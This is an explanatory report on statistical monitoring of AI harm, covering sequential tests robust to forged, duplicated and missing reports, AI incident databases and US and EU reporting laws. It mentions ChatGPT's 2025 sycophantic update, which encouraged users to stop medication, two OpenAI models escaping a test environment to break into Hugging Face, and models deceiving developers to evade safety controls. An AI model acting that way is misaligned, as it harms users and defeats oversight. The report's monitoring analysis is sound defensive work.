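An operator could use complaints that the model's answers cannot affect, such as failed payments, as negative controls. If these complaints rise by 20% after a news story, harm reports have probably risen for the same reason. Allowing for such bias can require far more data. In one scenario that Schuemie and colleagues simulate, μ and σ are both 0.2. Bias then inflates the count by 22% in a typical comparison and by more than 70% in one comparison out of 20. To allow for the bias in the other 19, the operator in the running example would have to treat 17 reports per million as normal. Detecting a true rate of 20 per million would then take nearly 12 million interactions instead of 0.8 million.

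Calibration also gives a weaker guarantee than the robust tests, because it assumes that the bias for the outcome of interest resembles a random draw from the biases of the negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this a leap of faith, though a smaller one than assuming no bias at all. If someone forged only one kind of harm report, the failed payments would be unaffected, so calibration would not detect the forgery.

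### Reports that later turn out to be wrong

Sequential tests usually assume that past data stay fixed, but health records change, for example when a doctor revises a diagnosis or an audit rejects an insurance claim. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give a small example in which each of four cases has a one-in-three chance of falling in the four weeks after vaccination if the vaccine is harmless. The probability that all four do is 1.2%, which is low enough for an early signal. If one of them turns out to have happened after those four weeks, the probability of at least three falling within them is 11.1%, and the signal should not have occurred.

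Some analysts freeze the data even when they know of errors, and others restart the test as if they had never looked. Silva and Maro instead propose that the analyst decide in advance how many wrongly added cases to allow for. The test then requires enough extra cases to keep its error level if that many are wrong. They simulated this for Poisson counts, with 1,000 runs per setting and a target error level of 5%.

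| Wrongly added cases | False alarms with no margin | False alarms with a matching margin | Average number of cases before a signal with that margin, if the risk has doubled and all cases are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 16.1 |
| 1 | 8.5% | 4.7% | 18.5 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 5.2% | 21.0 |
| 3 | 17.0% | 4.7% | 23.4 |

This is close to Khosravi and Huo's corruption tolerance, except that the analyst must fix the margin beforehand, whereas the tolerance is reported with each alarm. In the running example, an operator who waits for a tolerance of three needs E to reach 160 instead of 20. At a true rate of 20 per million, this takes about 1.3 million interactions instead of 0.8 million.

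Silva and Maro also reanalysed real data that a research team had extracted twice, several months apart. The first extract had 16 cases in the treated group and 4 in the comparison group, but one of the comparison cases was missing from the second extract. The ordinary test signalled at 16 treated cases, while a test with a margin of one needed 17. The product was known to cause the problem, so the margin would only have delayed a correct signal.

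Silva and Maro suggest that a margin of two is enough when about 10% of cases are in the wrong group. In their simulated example, more than two cases were misplaced, but errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled and the net error never exceeded two. This advice does not apply to forged reports, because their errors all go in the same direction.

### Comparing groups of users

Historical comparisons fail partly because reporting and recording change over time. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing groups within the same log. If publicity doubles everyone's reporting rate, each group's share of the reports stays the same. Their test also requires only the share of users in each group, not a count of total use.

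Let m be a group's share of all users and q its share of the reports. The test looks for groups with q > βm, meaning that the group is over-represented by more than a factor β. To interpret the result, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio,

ρ = P(report)/P(harm),

and the same ratio within the group, ρ_G. By Bayes' rule, over-representation is the product of a difference in reporting and a difference in risk:

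q/m = P(report | group)/P(report) = (ρ_G/ρ) · RR,

where RR is the group's risk of harm divided by the average risk. If ρ_G is at most b times ρ, then q ≥ βm implies

RR ≥ β/b.

For example, if no group's ratio is more than 25% above average and a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75, its members suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average user.

The test is the earlier bet on labelled interactions, with reports in place of interactions and βm in place of the tolerated probability. It multiplies the wealth of each group's bettor by

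1 + λ(X − βm),

where X is 1 if the next report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. An algorithm adjusts λ, between 0 and 1, after every report, and the alarm line is the number of groups divided by α.

Dai and colleagues replayed VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set α to 10%, which put the alarm threshold at 290. The table shows when each group would have been flagged in 2021.

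| Over-representation tested (β) | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

Young men have a raised risk of myocarditis after these vaccines, so the flags were correct. The order of the reports somewhat affects how early the test flags a group. It flagged at least one within the first 100 reports in about 80 of 100 random reorderings.

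Dai and colleagues already knew which condition to look for when they ran the replay, though they suggest that case studies from early 2021 could have prompted the same choice. Monitoring 100 conditions at once would require an alarm threshold of 29,000 to keep the same overall guarantee. The group shares are approximate because the vaccination data gave age and sex separately, and Dai and colleagues multiplied the age shares by the sex shares.

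### What false reports do to the comparison

A flag at β = 2 shows raised risk only if young men's report-to-incidence ratio is less than twice the average. False reports count towards that ratio, so a campaign of false reports about one group can break the assumption. Dai and colleagues therefore also adapt the earlier formula for turning a report rate into a harm rate, which treats false reports separately. Let t and f be the probabilities that a harmed and an unharmed member of the group report, each divided by the average reporting rate of the whole population. If t is greater than f and the group is over-represented by at least β, the share of its members who suffer harm is at least

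(β − f)/(t − f).

They chose β = 2 because they assumed that no group makes false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. With f = 2 the bound is zero, so under this assumption alone, the flag on 23 March shows that the vaccine harmed some young men but not how many.

Forgers can exploit small groups in particular. Suppose a share η of all reports are forged and all of them name one group whose risk is normal. The group's share of the reports is then η + (1 − η)m, which reaches βm when

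η = (β − 1)m/(1 − m).

Forging 5.3% of the reports is enough to make a group with 5% of the users look over-represented by a factor of 2, and forging 10.5% is enough for a factor of 3. The same 5.3% would raise the overall report rate in the running example only from 10 to about 10.6 per million. An operator who allows for 10% forgeries would have to test this group at β = 3.8 to show that it is over-represented by a factor of 2 among the genuine reports. Forgeries spread evenly over all users would instead dilute the group's share and delay the alarm.

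A burst of forged reports can also defeat this test. With β = 2 and a group of 5%, each report from the group multiplies the wealth by at most 1.9, so about ten forged reports in a row at the start are enough to reach 290. By Khosravi and Huo's rule, the corruption tolerance at the first alarm is always zero, because one report can carry the wealth only just past the threshold. The first flag in the myocarditis replay should therefore prompt a check of the reports before anyone changes policy.

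Honest differences in reporting can also be large. *Antigenic Variability a Potential Factor in Assessing Relationship Between Guillain Barré Syndrome* (2020) cites surveillance data in which the syndrome was four times as common among US military personnel as among civilians of similar age, and suggests strict military reporting as a possible reason. If that is the whole explanation, b is about 4 for military personnel, and they would have to be over-represented by a factor of more than 4 before the test showed any excess risk.

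Dai and colleagues tested the method's sensitivity to misleading reports on US mortgage data, where they could check the results against the true harms. They simulated the reports and defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. In a favourable scenario, 90% of the refused applicants with healthy finances reported, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. An unfavourable scenario reversed these figures. At β = 1.8, the betting test needed about 16,400 reports on average in the favourable scenario and 4,600 in the unfavourable one. The groups it flagged first had an average true relative risk of 1.98 and 1.76, respectively.

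Misleading reports therefore triggered the alarm earlier and caused it to flag less severely harmed groups, though these groups still had a real excess risk. The theory guaranteed a relative risk of only 1.8/2.7, or 0.67, in the unfavourable scenario, because one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average. A faster test, whose error guarantee holds only approximately, did worse, flagging groups with an average relative risk of just 1.05 at β = 1.6 in the same scenario.

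### Errors in sorting the reports

Someone also has to decide what each report is about. In *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing*, Kelly, Stanford and colleagues (2026) used software to find complaints of pain in the free text of Australian device reports. They compared pelvic mesh with hernia mesh and other mesh. Australia's regulator withdrew pelvic mesh as a treatment for pelvic organ prolapse in November 2017. All three of their methods, including MaxSPRT, would have signalled about three years earlier, in the second half of 2014.

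Clinicians checked the software by reading the mesh reports. It had found all 70 genuine pain reports about pelvic mesh and wrongly added 7 others, so 9% of the reports it labelled as pain were false. For hernia mesh, it found 3 of 4 genuine reports and added 5 false ones, so 63% were false. The false share was higher for hernia mesh because genuine pain reports were rarer; the software was no less accurate at rejecting reports that did not concern pain. The same effect makes small error rates so damaging when an operator labels every interaction.

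Kelly and colleagues then simulated 1,000 datasets with plausible sorting errors. Every method still signalled in every dataset, but the date varied. MaxSPRT signalled before the fourth quarter of 2014 in 21% of the datasets and after it in 17%. The signal persisted because the difference was so large, and the errors could have hidden a smaller one. By the clinicians' reading, 69% of pelvic mesh reports mentioned pain, compared with 27% of reports for the other meshes.

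To measure false alarms, they shuffled the mesh reports into two arbitrary groups 1,000 times and added sorting errors again. MaxSPRT signalled in fewer than 0.5% of these datasets, and the other two methods in 3.3% and 4.9%. The simulated errors were random, so they did not include anyone writing false reports or flooding the database at a chosen moment. In the real log, the number of pelvic mesh pain reports rose from 9 to 26 within one quarter of 2014. A rise in harm, publicity and a batch of delayed reports would all look like this in the counts.

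### How much reporting error a monitor could absorb

Researchers can measure under-reporting when they have a second source of cases. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2026) compared cases in the health records of the Valencia region in Spain with reports to the regional drug safety centre. Only 27.5% of the cases had been reported, although the syndrome is serious. It also cites work by Miller and colleagues in which the reported share ranged from 12% to 64%, depending on the vaccine.

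Incomplete reports are also common. *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine* (2026) examined 42 VAERS reports of possible Guillain–Barré syndrome. Of these, 28 had too little information or did not fit the standard definition. Rates for duplicates and hoaxes are harder to find. *Anaphylactic Reactions to COVID-19 Vaccines* (2023) lists duplicate records among the possible uncorrected errors in such databases but gives no rate.

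The next table shows each measured error as a forged share η or a suppressed share s in the running example. The last column gives the harm rate above which a robust monitor could distinguish a harmful model from one at the tolerated rate of 10 per million, if that row's error were the only one.

| Measured error | Equivalent share | Detectable harm rate (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 cases missing from a later extract | η = 5% | above 10.5 |
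| 7 of 77 pelvic mesh reports wrongly sorted as pain | η = 9% | above 11 |
| 28 of 42 Guillain–Barré reports unconfirmed | η up to 67% | above 30 |
| 72% of Guillain–Barré cases unreported in Valencia | s = 72% | above 36 |
| 36–88% of cases unreported, depending on the vaccine | s = 36–88% | above 16–83 |

A monitor could detect a doubling of the harm rate despite the errors in the first two rows, but not despite those in the third or fourth. If the errors in the third and fourth rows occurred together, the harm rate would have to exceed about 109 per million to be detected. These figures come from vaccines and implants, and people may report harm from an AI model more or less readily.

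The 67% is an upper limit, because an unconfirmed report may still be genuine. If the operator discarded all 28 unconfirmed reports and they were all genuine, it would lose two thirds of the real cases, and the detectable harm rate would again be 30 per million. Following up with the people who sent the reports is the only way to reduce both errors at once.

Under-reporting is much less of a problem if its extent is known and stable. If exactly 27.5% of harmful events led to a report, the operator could lower the tolerated report rate from 10 to 2.75 per million and detect a doubling after about 2.8 million interactions. Publicity makes this correction unreliable because it changes the share of events that are reported. The Valencia study found more complete reporting for viral-vector vaccines, the type linked to rare blood clots, than for mRNA vaccines, and suggests public alarm as a reason.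 If the share can lie anywhere between 12% and 64%, a model that causes the tolerated 10 harmful events per million could produce 6.4 reports per million. At 12% reporting, a model would have to cause more than 53 harmful events per million to exceed that.

The meningitis vaccine shows how hard it is to tell, after a safety alert, whether reports rose because of publicity or harm. VAERS had four reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome by the summer of 2005, and officials issued national alerts. By September 2006 there were 15 reports in the age group concerned. More adolescents had received the vaccine by then, but the alerts may also have prompted doctors to report cases they would otherwise not have reported.

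An operator could measure the reported share as the Valencia researchers did, by finding harmful conversations independently of the reports and checking how many led to one. But at 10 harmful events per million conversations, reviewers would have to read about 10 million randomly chosen conversations to find 100 harmful ones, and repeat this whenever publicity might have changed how people report.

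## Observation from AI incident logs and reporting rules

An operator can search its own conversations for unreported harm, though at great expense. Regulators and outside researchers usually cannot, so they rely on news stories, user complaints, legally required reports and any figures developers publish. A robust monitor using any of these sources would need a count of harmful events, a measure of exposure, a stable reporting method and a limit on corruption. Crash records of driverless cars in California come closest to supplying all four.

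### Catalogues of news stories

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue that volunteers build from news coverage. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Booth (2026) found in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that more incidents were reported in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024.

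This growth is poor evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that part of the rise reflects greater media scrutiny. He added that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those to the database. AI use has also grown quickly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and 300 million a year later. If use of other AI products had grown as fast, a 50% rise in incidents would mean fewer incidents per user.

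The database combines all news reports of an event into one entry, which is necessary for a monitor that counts events. Its 75 incidents with self-driving cars had 565 reports, an average of about 7.5 each. If every fault produced seven reports at once and the operator counted each of them, the monitor in the running example would have a 33–65% chance of a false alarm at the tolerated rate.

But one database entry can cover a single victim or thousands. Booth cites an estimate that, after an update in December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. That hourly figure is more than five times the number of incidents in the whole database two months earlier.

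Many entries also cannot be traced to a particular model. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, because a story about a scam, for example, may name the website where it appeared but not the tool used to make it. If the names were missing at random, the effect would be the same as suppressing a third of the reports. A model would then have to cause more than 15 harmful events per million interactions to be distinguishable from a model at the tolerated rate of 10, even if journalists covered every harmful event.

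Another catalogue, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, collects news stories automatically and contains many more duplicates. *A pragmatic classification framework* describes a search of this monitor for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. The search found 8 matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and stories about the problem in general left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

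A monitor that counted records would have registered an almost tenfold rise. Of the 85 records, 81 (95%) did not represent a separate case. If the operator left these records in and treated them as a forged share η, the monitor could detect only harm rates above about 210 per million. Merging them removes most of the problem, but requires someone to read the stories first.

The same search of the AI Incident Database found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful events rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that summarised a widespread problem, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A single entry of this kind can add more events to the estimate than all the individual reports combined.

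### A comparison with mandatory crash reports

California requires every company that tests driverless cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and its total driverless mileage once a year, and it penalizes companies that don't comply. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check how well the news-based database reflects what happens on the road.

Abraham and colleagues divided the course of each incident type into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". They used a set of rules to assign each month to a phase, based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. They applied the rules separately to the database and to the state's collision reports, then compared the results for January 2019 to February 2025.

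The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

(0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. (The study counts 85 months in this period, which has only 74, so its exact figures deserve some caution.)

Abraham and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the difference between what attracts media attention and what companies must report. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. In 46 of the 85 months, the database recorded no incidents and the state recorded at least one collision, so the phases could not match. Even if they had matched in all of the other 39 months, κ would have been at most 0.40. They matched in 13 of those 39 months, compared with about 8 expected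 by chance.

The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated (0.123). Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues conclude that late reporting is not the main reason for the mismatch. That conclusion is uncertain because news of an incident entered the database after an average delay of 170 days, and the delay varied from case to case. Shifting the whole series cannot correct for varying delays. With so few months, the data are also compatible with a correlation of about 0.3.

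An algorithm that looks for sudden changes found five in the state's series and three in the database, and only two coincided. The changes in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 appeared only in the state's series. Abraham and colleagues link these to the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise, a driverless-car company.

The comparison was slightly inexact because the database includes some incidents from outside California and some with Tesla cars, which a human was supervising. Its most serious weakness for a monitor is that it has so few incidents, an average of 0.59 self-driving incidents a month. Even if use had been constant and journalists had always covered the same share of crashes, the doubling bet would need about 13 months to detect a doubling, plus the delay before each incident reached the database. With ten collisions a month, which is well within the range of the state's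 data, the bet would need about three and a half weeks.

Abraham and colleagues found the database more useful when they read the stories themselves. They excluded the Tesla cases and those outside California, then identified Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the arrival of Cruise in June 2022 and its departure after a crash in October 2023. They conclude that expert reading can recover changes that the statistics miss. The evidence is thin, since they did the reading themselves in a study that also used the state's data. In the state's series, the algorithm found the nearest changes in December 2021 and August 2023, six months before Cruise's arrival and two months before its departure. Expert reading does not give a monitor a false-alarm guarantee, although experts who know the industry may well recognise when a new fleet arrives.

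### Miles driven and weaker measures of exposure

Driverless cars have the best exposure data of any AI system in these studies, because a mile is a clear unit and companies have to report how many they drive. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents stayed flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues infer that the number of incidents reflects growth in driving rather than worsening safety. But the decline in the rate has a p-value of 0.274, so it could easily be due to chance and does not establish that the cars became safer.

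Even this exposure figure comes too late for continuous monitoring, because collision reports come within ten days but the mileage may not arrive for a year. Until then, the regulator could assume the highest plausible mileage, which keeps the false-alarm guarantee but delays the alarm.

Nobody knows how much people use deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Abraham and colleagues estimated this from the number of users who had marked eight deepfake programs as favourites on GitHub, a website for sharing software. They halved the weight of each mark every 24 months. They also adjusted for media attention, using the number of Google searches for "deepfake".

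The adjusted series rose abruptly in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, although the raw number of incidents surged only in 2023. The result held after changes to several settings, including the rate at which old GitHub stars lost weight. But these checks cannot show that stars track the number of deepfakes people make, because someone may star a program and never run it, and a scammer may use it thousands of times without starring it.

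An uncertain exposure limits a monitor in the same way as forged or suppressed reports. Suppose the recorded exposure may be wrong by a factor u in either direction. A sound model could then show up to 10u reports per million recorded interactions, and a model with harm rate r could show as few as r/u. Detection is possible only if

r > 10u².

If u is 1.5, the harm rate has to exceed 22.5 per million, so a doubling is no longer detectable.

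### Separating harm from use and attention

*A pragmatic classification framework* proposes a way to judge trends when the data are this poor. The analyst first states who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event counts and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast they grew. The problem is "escalating" if both exposure and harm per exposure rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and "receding" if neither rises. The analyst leaves the problem unclassified when the estimates are too uncertain.

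Media attention matters less in this method because news stories provide only a minimum for the harm, while the main estimate comes from surveys, company figures and other sources. The method also compares two periods, so an error that stays the same in both cancels out. An operator who uses an earlier report rate as a baseline likewise assumes that reporting is stable.

The main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support about suicide or self-harm. The harmful event occurs when the chatbot fails to discourage either.

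| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Harm rose by two thirds while exposure tripled, so the classification is "mitigating". The share of conversations that were harmful fell, so the increase of 1.6 million harmful conversations does not show that chatbots became more dangerous, but reporting only the share could hide that increase.

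These numbers depend heavily on data from OpenAI. The example takes OpenAI's published share of ChatGPT users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning and applies it to every chatbot and every month, so the tripling of exposure reflects only growth in the number of users. The share multiplies both harm and exposure, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. The fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from OpenAI's figures on how often its models gave undesirable responses in challenging conversations. The 4 million figure is too high if ordinary conversations are easier to handle, and the fall is overstated if other companies' chatbots improved more slowly.

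The framework assigns "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. These weights assume that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. The analyst chose these factors by judgement, so the weights do not bound the probability of a false alarm. The method also compares whole years, so it misses a problem that appears and disappears within a single year.

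It works least well for deliberate harm. Attackers do not disclose how often they use AI, and failed attacks go unreported. Two other examples, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, could not be classified for lack of data.

### Developers' own measurements

A developer can count both harmful conversations and all the others. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the roughly 850 million weekly users it had in December 2025, that would be about 1.3 million people a week.

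The figure has a denominator, but it measures the share of users in distress, not the rate at which the model causes harm. Most of these users may have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT. The figure also counts users per week, so someone who has ten such conversations in a week counts once. To monitor harm, OpenAI would have to combine the figure with the share of these conversations in which the model responded badly, measured on ordinary traffic.

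OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to measure because small differences in method can change the result considerably. For example, suppose the software that labels the conversations wrongly flags one user in 2,000. Under the formula for turning a report rate into a harm rate, the true share is then 0.10% instead of 0.15% if the software catches every genuine case, and 0.20% if it catches only half of them.

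These errors matter less for a trend if they stay constant, but a company may improve its labelling software in the same month as its model. It can separate the two effects by running both versions of the software on the same stored conversations. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the conversations, and the company decides what to count and which results to publish.

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to group conversations with its model Claude by subject. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe Clio as a way to discover unexpected uses, and note that a collection of all chats reveals different things from reports in which users point out a problem. Clio could help identify which harms to monitor, but grouping conversations by subject does not show how many are harmful.

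### Complaints from users

Dai and colleagues propose that anyone affected by an AI system should be able to report a bad experience with it, and that someone should analyse the reports together and act on the pattern. The statistical test for over-represented groups is one way to analyse them. Such a scheme covers a single system, unlike a news catalogue, so the reports can reveal how that system behaves. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use. Wei and Heim (2026) add in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that some developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms do not always record what happened.

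Complaints on social media have worked as a substitute at least once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. The response was fast, but the problem affected many people at once and produced funny or shocking screenshots. Dai and colleagues contrast it with Reddit posts about users who developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation, which drew no comparable public response from the company.

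Even true reports break the monitor's assumptions when they spread through popular posts. One such post prompts other users to look for the same fault, so the report rate jumps without any change in the harm rate. Some users also deliberately provoked dangerous answers and posted them. Checking these posts against the stored conversations would confirm that the model gave the answers, although nobody was at risk. Auditors therefore also have to find out why the user wrote the prompt.

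The design of a reporting scheme can add to these problems. Dai and colleagues list the option of showing the public a running summary of the reports, which may encourage more people to contribute. The summary would also draw attention to the complaint with the most reports, and a forger could use it to time a burst of forged reports. Another option is to pay for reports that later prove to be true. This rewards accuracy but also attracts people who hope a weak report will pass the check, so the share of incoming reports that are forged could rise.

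The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to respond. A similar rule for AI would make the developer check every report against its records and would give the regulator both sides of each case. But developers would have an interest in rejecting genuine reports, so the regulator would still need to audit a random sample of the rejections.

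None of this gives an estimate of the share of records that are forged. The main analyses in Abraham and colleagues and *A pragmatic classification framework* deal with delays, duplicates and missing cases, and do not estimate the number of forged records.

### What the law requires developers to report

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four items that a report must contain, and IRMI lists the same four for New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 notice from the law firm Wiley, contrasts the two laws' deadlines.

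| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Contents | Date, reason the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same |
| Amount of use | Not among the required contents | Not among the required contents |
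| Public access | Exempt from the public-records law | Exempt from the public-records law |

New York's law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The reporting duty covers only "critical safety incidents". In California, according to the National Law Review, these include theft of, unauthorised access to, or loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". New York's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. California uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE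 Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A model that gave harmful medical advice in 20 conversations per million would therefore normally produce no report under either law. Even some major failures do not have to be reported. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California said the incident did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

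Statistical monitoring is also a poor fit for the incidents that do qualify. The doubling bet needs at least five reports to raise an alarm, and officials should not wait for five incidents this severe. A bet that multiplies the evidence by 20 or more could raise an alarm after one report, but a single forged report could then trigger a false alarm.

Reports can be forged because California accepts them from the public as well as from developers. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a portal where members of the public can report incidents confidentially. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The four required items do not include a transcript or any other evidence that would help distinguish genuine reports from invented ones.

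For developers, the greater temptation is to withhold reports. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine industries and found that few serve both learning and punishment well, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer information. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on its own work. The US aviation regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which has no power over airlines and can promise anonymity. An AI regulator that wants fewer suppressed reports could likewise give the incident log to a separate body.

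Outsiders will see little of what the states collect. Cal OES must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. With only annual totals, outsiders can check the harm rate once a year, so they lose most of the benefit of a test that can be checked continuously.

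Combining developers' data also hides a problem with a single model. If five developers have equal traffic, all at the tolerated rate, and one model's harm rate then doubles, the combined rate rises only from 10 to 12 per million. Even with a bet tuned to this increase, the combined monitor needs about 3.2 million interactions per developer to raise an alarm, compared with 0.78 million for a monitor of that model alone. The combined alarm also would not identify which model had the problem.

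The European Union's AI Act covers more systems. Article 73 requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems to national authorities, and Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *A pragmatic classification framework* points out that nobody is required to combine these reports or publish them. Article 72 also requires companies to collect and analyse data on high-risk systems after release, but does not specify a method. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Wei and Heim list China and South Korea as also having reporting duties for general-purpose AI. China's rules require companies to give users a way to report problems and to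 tell the government about illegal content.

California may soon change its incident reporting rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations to widen incident reporting and to require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing as well. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. If the reporting duty widened, the number of reports would jump on the day the definition changed, so the operator would have to set a new baseline.

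*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. A shared log would contain more incidents, but a developer may have to report the same incident to both California and New York. Unless the states match these reports before removing the names, each such incident would count twice in the e-value.

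### Which sources could support a robust monitor

The table compares the sources with the four inputs that a robust monitor needs.

| Source | Count | Exposure | Stability of reporting | Limit on corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News events, duplicates merged | None | Varies with media attention | None |
| OECD monitor | News stories, many duplicates | None | Varies with media attention | None |
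| Complaints on social media | Posts | Known only to the developer | Posts prompt more posts | None |
| State reports on frontier models | Very severe incidents only | Not required | New rules that may soon widen | None |
| OpenAI's figures on suicidal planning | Users flagged each week | Weekly users | Depends on the labelling method | Would require an outside audit |
| California driverless-car records | Collisions | Miles, reported yearly | Legal duty with penalties | Penalties, but no measured error rate |

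The driverless-car records lack only a limit on corruption, which the state could estimate by finding collisions in police or insurance records and checking how many the companies had reported. The researchers in Valencia used the same approach for cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome. The count would still need interpretation, because another driver may have caused a collision.

The developer of a chatbot is best placed to run a robust monitor because it knows the exposure, can check complaints against stored conversations, and knows when it changed the model or the reporting form. An outside auditor would need access to the same records to confirm the result.

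Neither Abraham and colleagues nor *A pragmatic classification framework* describes a public body or company that runs a robust sequential monitor on AI incident reports. *A pragmatic classification framework* states that there is no agreed way to analyse such data over time and no validated method for monitoring AI after release. A developer could be running such a monitor privately, and the incident reports that California and New York require would not reveal it.
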